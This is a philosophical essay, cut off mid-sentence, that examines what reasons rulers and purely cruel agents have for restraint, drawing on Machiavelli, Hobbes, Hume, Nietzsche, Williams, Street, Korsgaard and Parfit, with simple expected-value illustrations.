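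Machiavelli also says that killing fellow citizens and betraying friends cannot be called virtue, and that such methods can win power but not glory. *Virtù and the Example of Agathocles in Machiavelli's Prince* (Kahn, 1986) explains that critics disagree about how seriously to take this. Some think Agathocles made Machiavelli uncomfortable, while others see only an example of violence that worked. Russell Price argued that Agathocles earned glory as a general but lost it as a ruler because he took power by treachery. Kahn objects that Borgia also used trickery and violence, yet Machiavelli doesn't present him as someone who rose by crime. According to Kahn, Claude Lefort held that a prince who cares about glory will moderate his violence and take more interest in his people's welfare. If Lefort is right, this reason for restraint depends on wanting glory as well as security, so it doesn't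 apply to a prince who wants only to be safe.

### Win them over or crush them

Borgia's downfall illustrates a different piece of advice. In the third chapter of *The Prince*, on holding conquered provinces, Machiavelli says that men should be either well treated or crushed, because they can avenge light injuries but not serious ones. The danger from an injured man depends on how much he wants revenge and how able he is to take it. Suppose we score each from 0 to 1 and multiply them. A man the ruler has heavily fined might score 0.6 for desire and 0.8 for ability, for a danger of 0.48. A man the ruler has ruined might score 1 for desire but only 0.05 for ability, for a danger of 0.05. A contented man scores 0 for desire and poses no danger, so the heavy fine is by far the most dangerous of the three choices for the ruler.

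Kindness looks slightly better than ruin in this example, but only if it completely removes the desire for revenge. A well-treated man keeps all his strength, so if his desire for revenge were still 0.06, he would be more dangerous than the ruined man. Machiavelli didn't expect people to be that grateful. He thought they offer a prince their lives while the need is remote and turn against him when it is near.

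Machiavelli applies the rule to the choice between colonies and garrisons. A colony takes land and houses from a few people, who end up too poor and scattered to retaliate, while the rest keep quiet for fear of the same treatment. A garrison uses up the province's revenue and makes enemies of everyone as it moves around. The council treated a garrison as a harmless alternative to a massacre, but on his account garrisons do harm and are of little use. The poverty of the dispossessed may start as a by-product of settling the colonists, but Machiavelli relies on it to keep the dispossessed weak, so it is also instrumental harm.

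For the same reason, he recommends wiping out the family of a conquered province's former prince while leaving its laws and taxes alone. By that advice, Archelaus was right to drown the boy. In chapter 5 he says that the safest way to hold a city used to freedom is to destroy it or go and live there, because its people can always rally around the memory of liberty. This strongly supports Cleon's position.

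A ruler who has injured someone but left him with the power to take revenge has a reason to take away that power. Borgia had given Cardinal Giuliano della Rovere reason to fear him, but in 1503 he let the cardinals elect della Rovere pope. As Julius II, della Rovere worked against Borgia until he had ruined him. Machiavelli commented that anyone who thinks new favours make great men forget old injuries is deceiving himself.

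All this seems to conflict with his warning in *Of Cruelty and Clemency*, chapter 17 of *The Prince*, that a prince must avoid being hated. Machiavelli thinks it is safer for a prince to be feared than loved if he can't be both, because he controls whether people fear him but not whether they love him. A prince can be feared without being hated if he leaves his subjects' property and women alone and executes people only for an obvious reason. Property matters most, because men forget the death of their father sooner than the loss of their inheritance. And a prince who starts living by plunder will always find another excuse for it, whereas reasons for killing are rarer and soon pass.

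Yet colonists live on property taken from other people. The two chapters are consistent only if a prince can ignore the hatred of people who can't act on it. The dispossessed surely hate him, but they are too few and too poor to hurt him.

Machiavelli also argues that cruelty can be the more merciful policy. Borgia's cruelty brought peace and unity to the Romagna, a region of northern Italy, while the Florentines let Pistoia destroy itself to avoid being called cruel. A few executions hurt fewer people than disorder, which hurts everyone. This is a good reason for someone who cares about the people of Pistoia, but a prince who wants only security needs to care about them only as far as their ruin would weaken him.

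In chapter 7 Machiavelli describes how Borgia pacified the Romagna. Borgia gave full powers to a harsh governor, Remirro de Orco, who soon restored order and made himself hated. Borgia then had Remirro killed and left his body, cut in two, in the square at Cesena beside a block and a bloody knife. The sight left the people satisfied and stunned. Borgia had met the condition that cruelty must stop, and had directed the hatred it caused at Remirro, who was now dead.

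Machiavelli's evidence that harshness works is mostly striking cases with little to compare them with. He credits Hannibal's inhuman cruelty with keeping a mixed army from ever mutinying, and notes that the kinder Scipio's troops rebelled in Spain. But he also credits Hannibal with countless other virtues, so cruelty may not explain the difference. He also argues that a prince who recovers a rebellious province is harder to drive out again, because he uses the chance to punish the guilty and remove suspects. His example is Louis XII of France, who lost Milan the first time to Duke Lodovico alone and still lost it the second time, though that took a great coalition.

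### How much blood Machiavelli wanted

Sheldon Wolin's *Politics and Vision* (1960) popularised the idea that Machiavelli taught an "economy of violence". On this reading, he wanted a science of controlled force, so that rulers would use no more than they needed. Wolin contrasted him with Augustine, who thought that no imperial greatness could atone for the violence with which Romulus founded Rome. The York University lecture *Machiavelli, Political Morality and an "Economy of Violence"* (2010) reports that many, if not most, interpreters no longer see Machiavelli as the height of immorality.

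John McCormick's *The People's Princes* (2025) describes a Machiavelli who endorses much more violence. In *Violence according to Machiavelli*, a hostile review, the historian David Wootton says McCormick reads Machiavelli as a radical democrat who wanted tyrannical princes to prepare for popular government by spilling "actual blood". McCormick sees much merit in what he calls "senatocide", killing the senators while they are gathered in one room, as Agathocles did.

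Wootton answers with the story that opens McCormick's book. When Hannibal was threatening Capua and its people had turned against their senate, Pacuvius locked the senators up. He told the people they could execute the senators one by one, provided they first agreed on a replacement for each. They couldn't agree, so nobody was killed, and the senators went back to governing, knowing that they now depended on the people's consent. McCormick replies that the people might well have voted to kill a few senators. Wootton thinks this misses the point of the story, since Pacuvius had promised to save the senators and knew what he was doing. But Wootton finds McCormick convincing about Machiavelli's *History of Florence*, which McCormick reads as showing that the Florentines achieve nothing worthwhile because they are addicted to moderate policies.

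The two readings are easier to reconcile than this suggests. A ruler who uses no more cruelty than he needs may still need a great deal. Machiavelli counts the slaughter of a whole senate as cruelty well used because he thinks it led to years of secure rule. He can consistently object to needless bloodshed and also think that the Florentines shed too little blood.

Winter's *Machiavelli and the Imagination of Cruelty* rejects the assumption that cruelty works by forcing people to obey. It reads Machiavelli as saying that cruelty achieves its political effects through spectacular and gratuitous violence. Winter's book *Machiavelli and the Orders of Violence* likewise treats violence as something rulers design for people to see, remember and retell. For example, cutting Remirro's body in two did nothing further to him, but it wasn't strictly gratuitous, since Borgia wanted the people of Cesena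 to see it. A ruler with an audience can have an instrumental reason for mutilation and display that would be pointless if only the victim mattered.

### Hobbes on striking first

Machiavelli advised princes who already had subjects, but in *Leviathan* (1651) Thomas Hobbes starts with people who have no ruler. He argues in chapter 13 that such people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with the help of others. This equality gives them equal hope of getting what they want, so when two of them want something that only one can have, each tries to destroy or subdue the other. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to join forces and take it, perhaps along with his life or liberty.

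Hobbes thinks that the most reasonable way for people to protect themselves is "anticipation", which means using force or trickery to master everyone they can, until they see no other power great enough to endanger them. But some people, he says, enjoy contemplating their own power in acts of conquest, and pursue it further than their security requires. Because of them, people who would otherwise be glad to live quietly within modest bounds can't survive for long by defence alone, so they have to conquer too.

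Suppose a man who strikes first survives 80 per cent of the time. A man who waits always survives if no attack comes, and survives 40 per cent of the time if one does. If one neighbour in five attacks because he enjoys conquest, and the rest do not attack, waiting gives the man a 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 chance of survival, so he waits. Now suppose half of the other neighbours, or 40 per cent of the total, attack out of fear. The chance of an attack rises to 60 per cent, and his chance of survival if he waits falls to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. He now does better to strike first, although most of the people he fears want only to be safe. Economists have since put volunteers in much the same position in laboratory experiments.

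Harm of this kind is instrumental, and Hobbes says people should be allowed to do it. His argument supports mastering others, which need not involve killing them. Once someone is under control and can't become a threat again, the argument gives no reason to hurt him.

### Revenge that looks only backward

Hobbes's laws of nature are rules, found by reason, for preserving oneself, and the most basic is to seek peace. The sixth, in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, requires people to pardon offenders who repent and give guarantees for the future. The seventh requires people taking revenge to consider the good that will follow, not the size of the past evil, so they may punish only to correct the offender or guide others. Hobbes thinks the seventh follows from the sixth, because once an offender has guaranteed the future, punishment could only be for the past offence, which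 the sixth law requires people to forgive.

He then adds an independent argument:

1. An end is always something in the future.
2. Revenge that ignores the example it sets and any profit to come is just glorying in someone else's hurt.
3. Such revenge therefore serves no end.
4. Glorying to no end is vainglory and contrary to reason, so anyone who takes this revenge hurts someone without reason.
5. Hurting people without reason tends to bring on war.
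6. The law of nature forbids what brings on war, so it forbids this revenge, which people commonly call cruelty.

The danger of war gives the avenger a reason to avoid a harm he merely had no reason to inflict, because he now has something to lose. Hobbes supports the premise about war in his explanation of the next law, where he says that most men would rather risk their lives than go without revenge. People who have suffered a pointless injury are therefore likely to fight back even when it is unwise.

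Hobbes's law forbids less than it seems to. Cleon wanted to kill the Mytilenians partly to teach other cities a lesson, and the law allows punishment that guides others. He and Diodotus disagreed about what future good the killing would do, which is what Hobbes tells punishers to consider. The law does condemn Cleon's wish to act before the Athenians' anger cooled. The duty to pardon would also have protected any Mytilenians who repented and could guarantee their future loyalty, though Cleon would have denied that any of them could.

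Hobbes had already given nearly the same argument in *De Cive*, which appeared in Latin in 1642 and in English in 1651. There he explains more directly that revenge of this kind has no end because it concerns only the past, and an end must lie in the future. He also makes the stronger claim that a few laws of nature, such as the bans on drunkenness and cruelty, hold even in war. People need not act on most of the laws of nature when others ignore them, because anyone who did would be easy prey. But Hobbes says he can't understand how drunkenness or cruelty could help bring about peace or preserve anyone.

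This wartime argument is weaker than it looks. Since cruelty can't start a war that is already under way, Hobbes relies on its being useless, but a useless act may still do the agent no harm. Drunkenness, by contrast, endangers the drunkard himself. Hobbes could say that cruelty prolongs a war or makes the enemy fight harder, as Diodotus did, but then the ban would hold only where that was true. Elsewhere he describes robbers of earlier times who avoided cruelty and left their victims their lives, oxen and farm tools. He credits their sense of honour, though a robber who hopes to rob the same people again also has a practical reason to leave the oxen.

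### Can revenge be its own end?

Hobbes's theory of value is hard to reconcile with his claim that backward-looking revenge serves no end. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* he says that a man calls good whatever he desires, and that nothing is good simply and absolutely. If a man wants to see his enemy suffer, the suffering is good to him. Although the offence is past, the suffering and the pleasure he will take in it are still to come, so his revenge seems to have an end.

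The definitions in the same chapter make this problem worse. Revengefulness is the desire to hurt someone to make him condemn something he has done, and his regret would also lie in the future. Vainglory is joy in power that a man only imagines he has or has been told he has by flatterers. A victor who has beaten his enemy has real power, so his joy isn't vain in that sense, though it may be wrong in other ways.

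Hobbes might reply that nobody wants harm for its own sake. In chapter 6 he defines cruelty as contempt for other people's calamities, or little sense of them, which comes from being secure oneself. He adds that he can't conceive of a man taking pleasure in others' great harms "without other end of his own". But if everyone who enjoys a great harm has some further end, such as feeling powerful, then so does the man who glories in revenge. Hobbes can't easily maintain both that people take revenge for no further end and that nobody enjoys great harm without one.

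Hobbes's argument is easier to defend as a claim about the harmful consequences of revenge. In *De Cive*, he complains that people greedily prefer present goods to future ones and don't foresee the evils that come with them. He says people disagree about present goods but can agree that peace is good, because they use reason to judge the future. He can therefore allow that revenge is pleasant and still say it isn't worth the danger. If a man values his revenge at 5 and his life at 100, he should refrain whenever revenge would raise his risk of death by more than five percentage points.

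On this version, the man must value his life much more than his revenge. Yet Hobbes has just said that most men would rather risk their lives than go unrevenged. He thinks passion carries them away, but if good is whatever a man desires, it is hard to see why a man who calmly preferred revenge to safety would be mistaken. For the argument to hold, the man must also be in some danger. If nobody can retaliate, he risks nothing by taking revenge, and even a mild pleasure in it gives him a reason to do so.

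### The Fool and his confederates

Hobbes met a similar objection to keeping promises. In chapter 15 he introduces a Fool who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Fool admits that people make covenants and that we may call it injustice to break them, but he asks why that should matter if breaking one benefits him, particularly when the benefit is great enough that he can ignore other people's power as well as their blame. One of Hobbes's examples is an heir who kills his father, the king, to get the crown. If the most reasonable actions are those that best serve one's ends, it seems the murder could be reasonable, and Polus had said much the same about Archelaus.

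Hobbes limits his reply to cases where the other party has already kept his side of the bargain, or where some power can make him keep it. He points out that a lucky result doesn't make an action reasonable if it could be expected to end in the agent's destruction. He argues that nobody can survive a war of all against all on his own strength or cleverness, so everyone needs allies. A man who declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can join or stay in a group only if its members misjudge him. He can't reasonably count on that, and if the group throws him out, he dies. Hobbes also says that an attempt to win a crown by rebellion can't reasonably be expected to succeed, and that success would teach others to try it too.

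The argument about confederates is strong against a Fool who announces his principles, but a Fool who keeps quiet has to estimate his chance of being caught. If breaking a promise would gain him 20 and expulsion would lose him 100, he should keep the promise whenever the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. Hobbes's argument works only if the Fool never has good grounds for a lower estimate, and people sometimes do. In the twentieth century David Gauthier tried to answer the Fool by asking what kind of person it is rational to become, rather than whether each single choice is rational.

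Even a complete answer to the Fool would protect only the people he needs. Agathocles had his soldiers' help in killing the senators, and Oliverotto had help with his killings from some citizens of Fermo and the powerful Vitelli family. Hobbes holds that there is no injustice where there is no covenant. A group whose members are honest with each other could therefore massacre outsiders without giving any member cause to distrust the rest. On this reasoning, they would have reason to spare the outsiders only if the outsiders might some day be useful or dangerous.

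### When nobody can threaten the agent

Hobbes's case for restraint depends almost entirely on people being roughly equal in power. Pointless harm brings war because victims can fight back, and the Fool needs confederates because he is not strong enough alone. Without that equality, the argument for striking first also fails, because an agent already safe from everyone loses its main reason to attack, which is to protect itself by mastering others.

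A sovereign is the nearest thing to such an agent in Hobbes's theory, and Larry May thinks the theory can restrain a sovereign. In *A Hobbesian Approach to Cruelty and the Rules of War* (2013), he argues that Hobbes laid the groundwork for a moral approach to the rules of war, including the ban on cruelty. May suggests dropping contempt from the definition of cruelty and tying cruelty more closely to necessity, so that an army could break the ban without despising its victims.

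In *Why Hobbes Cannot Limit the Leviathan*, a commentary on May's *Limiting Leviathan*, Arvan accepts that Hobbes wanted rulers to restrain themselves but denies that he gave them a sound reason to. Hobbes sometimes says that breaking a promise is a kind of self-contradiction, because the promiser wills an act and then wills its opposite. Arvan replies that people change their minds all the time without contradicting themselves. That leaves only instrumental reasons, and whether a ruler has those depends on the circumstances. Dictators often treat people brutally to warn their opponents, who would take mercy for weakness. Arvan also argues that if people are as untrustworthy as Hobbes says, a ruler who treats them fairly may be giving them a chance to overthrow him.

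Arvan's examples show that a ruler can gain by repression, but they don't refute the seventh law, which allows brutality that frightens opponents because it has a future purpose. They do show how much the law leaves to the ruler's judgement. Cruelty in Hobbes's sense is harm with no such purpose, and the objection to his case against it is that a ruler whom nobody can threaten may not suffer for being cruel.

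Perhaps no human being is ever that safe. Hobbes's remark that the weakest can kill the strongest applies to kings, who have to sleep, and a cautious tyrant should allow for a small chance that his victims will reach him. A king also needs people to farm, fight and pay taxes. These reasons for restraint weaken as his guards improve and he needs his subjects less. Hobbes accepted the implication in a later chapter of *Leviathan*, on God's right to rule, where he says that if any man had had irresistible power, there would have been no reason why he should not rule everyone at his own discretion.

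Hobbes didn't think security would make people gentle either. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, he describes a restless desire for "power after power" that ends only in death. He explains it mainly by fear, since a man can't be sure of keeping what he has without getting more. But even kings, who have the most power, find new desires once they have secured it at home by laws and abroad by wars. Some want ease and sensual pleasure, others flattery for their skill in an art, and others fame from new conquests. In chapter 6, Hobbes says that security also makes people less sensitive to what others suffer, so a king who chooses conquest will probably care little about the people in his way.

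## From Hume to the present: agents who want harm for its own sake

Hobbes had trouble explaining what was wrong with a man who calmly cared more about revenge than about his own safety. Nearly a century later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that such a man wasn't being irrational. Hume thought people could use reason to learn what exists and what causes what, but not to settle what to want for its own sake, so someone who wants other people to suffer makes no mistake just by wanting it. Hume doubted that any human being wanted this without provocation, while Friedrich Nietzsche thought it had once been normal. Since 1999 philosophers have also argued about whether an imaginary emperor, who by definition wants others to suffer, would have any reason to stop.

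### What reason can condemn

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739-40), Hume argues that reason alone never makes anyone act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and without that wish the arithmetic would not move him. Similarly, someone who expects pleasure or pain from a thing is already drawn to it or repelled by it, and reasoning about causes shows him what leads to it. If he cares about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one produces the other makes no difference to him. Hume infers that reason can't hold a desire back either, because only a contrary impulse can do that and reason alone can't produce one.

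Hume also argues that a passion can't be false because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent the world. A man's anger is no more a claim about the world than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall. We can call a passion unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person chooses means that won't achieve his end. Even then, strictly speaking, the mistake is in his judgement. Hume concludes that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the ...", to accept one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort, or to prefer a lesser good of one's own to a greater one.

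Hume allows that reasoning can remove a desire. Someone who wants a fruit because he expects it to be delicious stops wanting it when he learns that it isn't. Someone who wants to do something only as a means becomes indifferent to it when he learns that it won't work. So if the Athenians had wanted the massacre at Mytilene only to prevent revolts, learning that it would prevent none would have made them indifferent to it, not opposed to it. Hume also says that passions give way "without any opposition" the moment we see the mistake. This seems too optimistic, since Piso ordered a man executed for murder and went ahead with it after the supposed victim turned up alive. Hume could reply that by then Piso wanted something else.

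Hume argues that when people say reason has overcome passion, a calm passion has usually overcome a violent one. Calm passions cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. His examples include benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, but also resentment. A person may therefore restrain a sudden fury out of kindness or out of a settled wish to do more damage later.

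### Whether anyone is malicious without provocation

Hume says that when someone injures him, he often feels a violent resentment that makes him want that person to suffer, apart from any pleasure or advantage to himself. This is terminal harm, and Hume treats it as ordinary. He finds it harder to believe in malice towards people who have done nothing to provoke it.

In *Of malice and envy*, an earlier chapter of the *Treatise*, Hume defines malice as an unprovoked desire to harm someone in order to enjoy comparing their condition with one's own. He argues that people judge things by contrast, as when the same water feels hot to a cold hand and cold to a hot one. Another person's misery is painful to us when we consider it by itself, but comparing it with our own condition pleases us because it gives us a livelier sense of our own happiness.

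In malice of this kind, harm is a means. A malicious man who could get the same pleasure from a promotion, or from a false rumour that his neighbour was ruined, would have no need to hurt anyone. He would also mostly choose victims near his own rank, because people compare themselves mainly with those close to them in rank. A common soldier envies his sergeant more than his general. By that reasoning, a ruler far above his subjects should get little pleasure from their misery, although Hume also says that the great take a double pleasure in authority when they compare themselves with their slaves.

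In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume writes that "absolute, unprovoked, disinterested malice" has perhaps never existed in any human heart. He relies mostly on what readers know about themselves. He asks whether a man out walking would tread as willingly on the gouty toes of someone he has no quarrel with as on the hard pavement. If not, the man has a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on retaliation. Even a very weak preference of this kind rules out gratuitous harm. Most people on the council that put down the revolt would presumably have such a preference.

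Hume's example of a walker who avoids stepping on someone's gouty toes supports only a limited conclusion, since the walker gains nothing by stepping on them. Hume says that interest, revenge and envy can pervert our natural goodwill, and rulers deciding what to do with a defeated town usually have at least one of these motives.

Hume doubts that unprovoked malice exists, but a few pages earlier he had blamed the cruelty of Nero and Tiberius on "causeless fear or unprovoked malice". He now suggests that Nero may have acted out of constant fear and resentment. If Nero's cruelty had been entirely voluntary, Hume argues, Nero would have steadily approved of his henchman Tigellinus over Seneca and Burrus, the advisers who tried to restrain him. Nero did come to rely on Tigellinus, and he ordered Seneca to kill himself. That doesn't prove Nero was malicious, because a frightened emperor also had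 uses for Tigellinus, but it makes Nero weak evidence for Hume's view.

Hume also describes what a completely malicious creature would be like. Its feelings would be the reverse of human feelings, so whatever brought misery and disorder would please it. His nearest human example is Timon of Athens, the famous man-hater, who hugged the young Alcibiades because he expected him to bring disaster on the city. Hume attributes even this more to spleen than to deep malice.

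### Nietzsche on the pleasure of hurting people

Nietzsche also wrote about disinterested malice, and in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) he claimed that early societies had treated it as a normal human trait. He began by asking why early law let creditors hurt or mutilate a debtor who failed to pay, when doing so did not recover the money. Under Rome's Twelve Tables, it made no difference how much or how little the creditors cut off.

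Nietzsche's answer is that the creditor accepted, as repayment, the pleasure of hurting someone who couldn't resist. Nietzsche refuses to explain this pleasure by revenge, because that would leave unexplained why hurting anyone is satisfying. This is a fair objection to Hume, who takes resentment for granted.

As evidence, Nietzsche says that royal weddings were unthinkable without executions and that noble households kept someone to torment. He adds that the first readers of *Don Quixote* laughed at scenes that modern readers find painful. He admits that all this is conjecture. His examples suggest that crowds enjoyed watching people suffer, but they don't show what the crowds enjoyed about it.

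Five years earlier, in section 13 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche had explained cruelty as a means to something else. He says that people both help and hurt others to exercise power over them. Pain works better on someone who doesn't yet feel our power, because people look for the cause of their pain but not of their pleasure. We are kind to those who already depend on us, since adding to their power adds to our own. He thinks that hurting people is seldom as pleasant as being kind to them, that it risks revenge and failure, and that it is a sign we still lack power.

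The two accounts fit together fairly well. In the *Genealogy*, the creditor enjoys his cruelty more the lower his own rank is, because for once he can treat someone as beneath him. This makes sense if he enjoys the power and feels it through the debtor's pain.

If Nietzsche is right, an agent sure of its power has less use for cruelty, which is the opposite of what Hobbes's argument led us to fear. The *Genealogy* describes communities that punish more mildly as they grow stronger, and imagines one so powerful that it lets offenders go free because its parasites don't matter to it. But power here only removes a motive for harm, and such a community would presumably not go far out of its way to avoid crushing its parasites. Nietzsche also thought that proud people despise easy prey and enjoy facing men of unbroken spirit who could be their enemies, so a strong state's neighbours may have more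 to fear than its weakest subjects.

This way of explaining cruelty can be taken too far. People generally feel pleasure when they get what they want. If that pleasure always counted as the real end, nobody would want anything else for its own sake, not even their children's happiness. Offering a harmless substitute separates the cases too: a cruel man who wants only the feeling of power will accept a drug that gives it to him, while one who wants the suffering will refuse. Psychologists have since measured how much people will give up to hurt others. But even if Hume was right that nobody is purely malicious, we can still ask what a purely malicious agent would have reason to do.

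### Williams and the cruel husband

Kant thought that knowing an act is right is enough to give a person a reason to do it. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) explains, Bernard Williams disagreed, arguing that reason can move a person only by connecting with a motive they already have, such as a desire. He called reasons that connect in this way "internal" and reasons of Kant's kind "external".

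A person can be wrong about her internal reasons. In Williams's famous example, someone wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in a bottle is gin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she has no reason to drink it on a desire-based theory that bases reasons on the facts rather than on her beliefs. So on Williams's view, people have reason to do what they could come to want by getting their facts right and thinking clearly, starting from their current motives, rather than whatever they feel like doing.

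Williams imagined a man who treats his wife badly. Someone tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, and when he asks what it is, the person answers, "Because she is your wife." He says that he doesn't care. Suppose he really doesn't, and that no amount of clear thinking would lead him from anything he does care about to treating her better. Williams was willing to call this man selfish and brutal, and to say that things would be better if he were nicer, but not to say that he has a reason to be nicer. He thought that claim would add nothing to the other criticisms except the false suggestion that the man had failed to reason properly.

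The argument depends on the idea that a reason for someone to act must be capable of moving him. If a consideration would not move the husband even after he had understood everything and thought it through, it is hard to see what makes it *his* reason. An opponent could answer that the husband is like a man deaf to music, who can't be argued into hearing what is good in a quartet even though it is good. Wilson (2016), in *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy*, sides with Williams but thinks his position needs some adjustments.

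In practice, the husband may have more reason to change than he notices. He might want his children to respect him, or fear growing old alone. Williams thought blame sometimes works this way, by appealing to a person's wish to be respected by people he respects. Men with no such wishes are rare, but that doesn't help a woman who is married to one.

The husband needn't enjoy hurting his wife, either. He lacks a reason to be kind, but he may also lack a reason to be cruel. We need a different example for an agent who wants to do harm.

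### The coherent Caligula

In a 1999 article on Christine Korsgaard's lectures about Kantian ethics, Allan Gibbard described an "ideally coherent Caligula" who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs that would explain this desire, his aims don't conflict, and he is good at choosing the means to achieve them.

The philosopher Sharon Street accepts that the coherent Caligula has reason to torture people. She is a constructivist, meaning she thinks reasons exist only because creatures value things. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post on her paper of the same name, gives her definition: something is a reason for me to act if my judgement that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of my other judgements about reasons. Caligula's judgement that he should torture people survives because all his other judgements agree with it.

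For Street, instrumental rationality is also part of what it is to make such judgements. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* illustrates this with someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately. If only a plane will get her there in time, she has a reason to take one, even if she hasn't realised it. By the same principle, if Caligula has conclusive reason to make a prisoner suffer and only the rack will do it, he has a reason to use the rack, even if he hasn't thought of it. Instrumental rationality here counts against restraint, because he would be making a mistake by his own standards if he let the prisoner go and got nothing in return.

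The same article also mentions the complaint that constructivism seems to give people too few reasons as well as too many. If constructivism is right, someone who sees no reason to save a drowning child, even when he could do so without any sacrifice, may not have one.

According to the blog post, Street has four replies to people who find her conclusion about Caligula repugnant. One is that his beliefs and values would have to fit together perfectly, and probably no real person's do. This is a good reply about people. In one of her examples, a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life, but the chilli contains nuts that she is allergic to. The second judgement takes priority because so much else that she values supports it. Most torturers probably also value friends, principles or religious beliefs more deeply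 than cruelty, and if they do, then on Street's view they have reason to stop. But this depends on what else the torturer values, and he could resolve the conflict by caring less about his friends. The reply also doesn't limit what other kinds of mind might want, and writers on artificial intelligence have since argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal.

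Street next replies that Caligula's having a reason to torture would seem less strange if we imagined him in vivid detail. She treats Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except when it will happen on a future Tuesday, similarly. Street imagines someone who becomes as detached from pain every Tuesday as a monk walking on hot coals, and he no longer seems so irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that she has changed the example, because this man's pain hardly makes him suffer on Tuesdays. Suppose he must choose between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday when he will be tricked into thinking it is Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays as such. If he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever.

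The objection also applies to Caligula. He is most likely to become understandable if we add that he is afraid, feels small beside other men, or needs to feel his power. Hume explained Nero in much the same way. Each of these details gives Caligula an end beyond the suffering, so he is no longer the man Gibbard described, who wants suffering for its own sake.

Street's other two replies concern how the rest of us may respond to Caligula. We can condemn him, because his reasons are not ours, and we would be within our rights to stop him. Barros (2019) defends a view close to Street's in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents* and tries to show that such condemnation can be a real disagreement. If reasons depend on each person's values, then a victim who says that the torture is wrong and a Caligula who says that it isn't might just be reporting different tastes. Barros favours a theory of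 language on which the two assert and deny the same claim, and so contradict each other, even though the truth of what each says depends on the speaker's own standards. Caligula would still have no reason to listen. Of Street's two replies, only the right to stop him could make much difference to what he has reason to do.

### Does valuing oneself mean valuing others?

Korsgaard's lectures imply that nobody could be an ideally coherent Caligula. She says people can step back from any desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. To answer, a person needs some idea of who he is, such as a father or an emperor, that makes some things worth doing and others not. He needs such an idea because he is human and can't act without reasons. His humanity, by which she means this capacity to choose for reasons, is therefore the source of all his reasons, and he has to value it if he values anything.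 So Caligula can't think it worthwhile to make people suffer unless he thinks his own capacity to choose matters.

Korsgaard acknowledges that this argument, even if it is right, shows only that Caligula must value his *own* humanity. To show that he must also value other people's, she argues that reasons are public by nature, so he can't treat his own humanity as a source of reasons while denying that his victim's is one too.

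In reply, Caligula can agree that his prisoner has as good a reason to escape as Caligula has to keep him locked up, but deny that this gives Caligula any reason to help him. A general can likewise see that the enemy has an excellent reason to hold a bridge without having any reason to help them hold it. To show that Caligula is mistaken, a Kantian must show that recognising someone else's reason means sharing it, at least in part. Many people do share each other's reasons in this way, but they usually care about each other already.

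Street objects to an earlier step, the claim that "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity", which she thinks is ambiguous. It could mean that there is a reason to value humanity whatever anyone thinks, in which case Korsgaard has assumed a value-based theory. Or it could be like "to be a parent, you need to have children", which is true but gives nobody a reason to have children. On this second reading, someone who didn't value his humanity would not count as an agent. David Enoch makes a related point by imagining a "shmagent", who accepts that agents must value certain things but asks why he should be an agent.

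Some Kantians have replied to Street by appealing to the instrumental principle, which she accepts. An agent has to be alive to do anything, even to kill himself. So every agent has a reason to want the things that all action requires, whatever his ends are. Alan Gewirth's moral philosophy starts from a similar thought. If the argument works, instrumental rationality gives Caligula some reasons that don't depend on his tastes. But they are reasons to protect his own life and freedom to act, and Hobbes showed how easily such reasons become reasons to attack first. They give him no reason to spare the prisoner unless the Kantian can also show that Caligula's reasons to protect his own agency extend to the prisoner's, and the instrumental principle doesn't help with that.

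### Parfit's answer

Someone who holds a value-based theory can accept that Caligula is perfectly coherent and still think he ought to stop. Parfit defended a theory of this kind in *On What Matters*. According to Kirchin's summary in *Reading Parfit* (2017), the book begins by attacking the view that our reasons depend only on our desires and aims.

Parfit argued against desire theorists, who hold that we have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil our fully informed desires. If "have most reason" only means "would best fulfil our desires", their claim is a tautology. To make a substantial claim, they have to mean that we really ought to act this way. But this would imply that someone who knows all the facts and most wants to go through terrible pain has most reason to do so. Parfit thought this incredible and rejected the theory.

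Not everyone will find it incredible. Hume said that preferring one's own lesser good is not contrary to reason, and a follower of his could say the same about preferring pain, and add that hardly anyone does prefer it. Street would probably want to know more about the man before deciding.

Parfit's case is also about the agent's own pain, whereas Caligula's victims are other people. An egoist could accept that his own agony gives him a reason to avoid it, whatever he wants, and still deny that anyone else's pain gives him a reason to do anything. Parfit's side therefore has to add that a person's suffering gives reasons to everyone, including whoever is causing it. Most people already accept this, but Parfit's case doesn't prove it.

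Street's main objection to theories like Parfit's is about how we could know moral truths that don't depend on what anyone values. Our moral judgements have a long evolutionary history, and she asks how that messy process could have led us to such truths. Parfit's defenders can ask whether the same worry would undermine our knowledge of mathematics. They can also say they are surer that Caligula should stop than of any theory about where that judgement came from.

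If Parfit is right, Caligula has a strong reason to spare his victims, but he could not discover it by working out how to get what he wants. He might also learn of it and not care. Parfit could then call him unreasonable, much as Williams called the husband brutal, but that would not make his victims any safer.

### What restraint costs a cruel agent

Caligula still has reasons for restraint that all these philosophers can accept, because other people may make him pay. With invented numbers, suppose that one act of cruelty is worth 5 to him, and that he would lose 1,000 if his subjects overthrew him. If the cruelty raises the risk of that by 2 percentage points, it costs him 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and he abstains. If it raises the risk by only 0.1 points, it costs him 1, and he does it. In general, he goes ahead whenever

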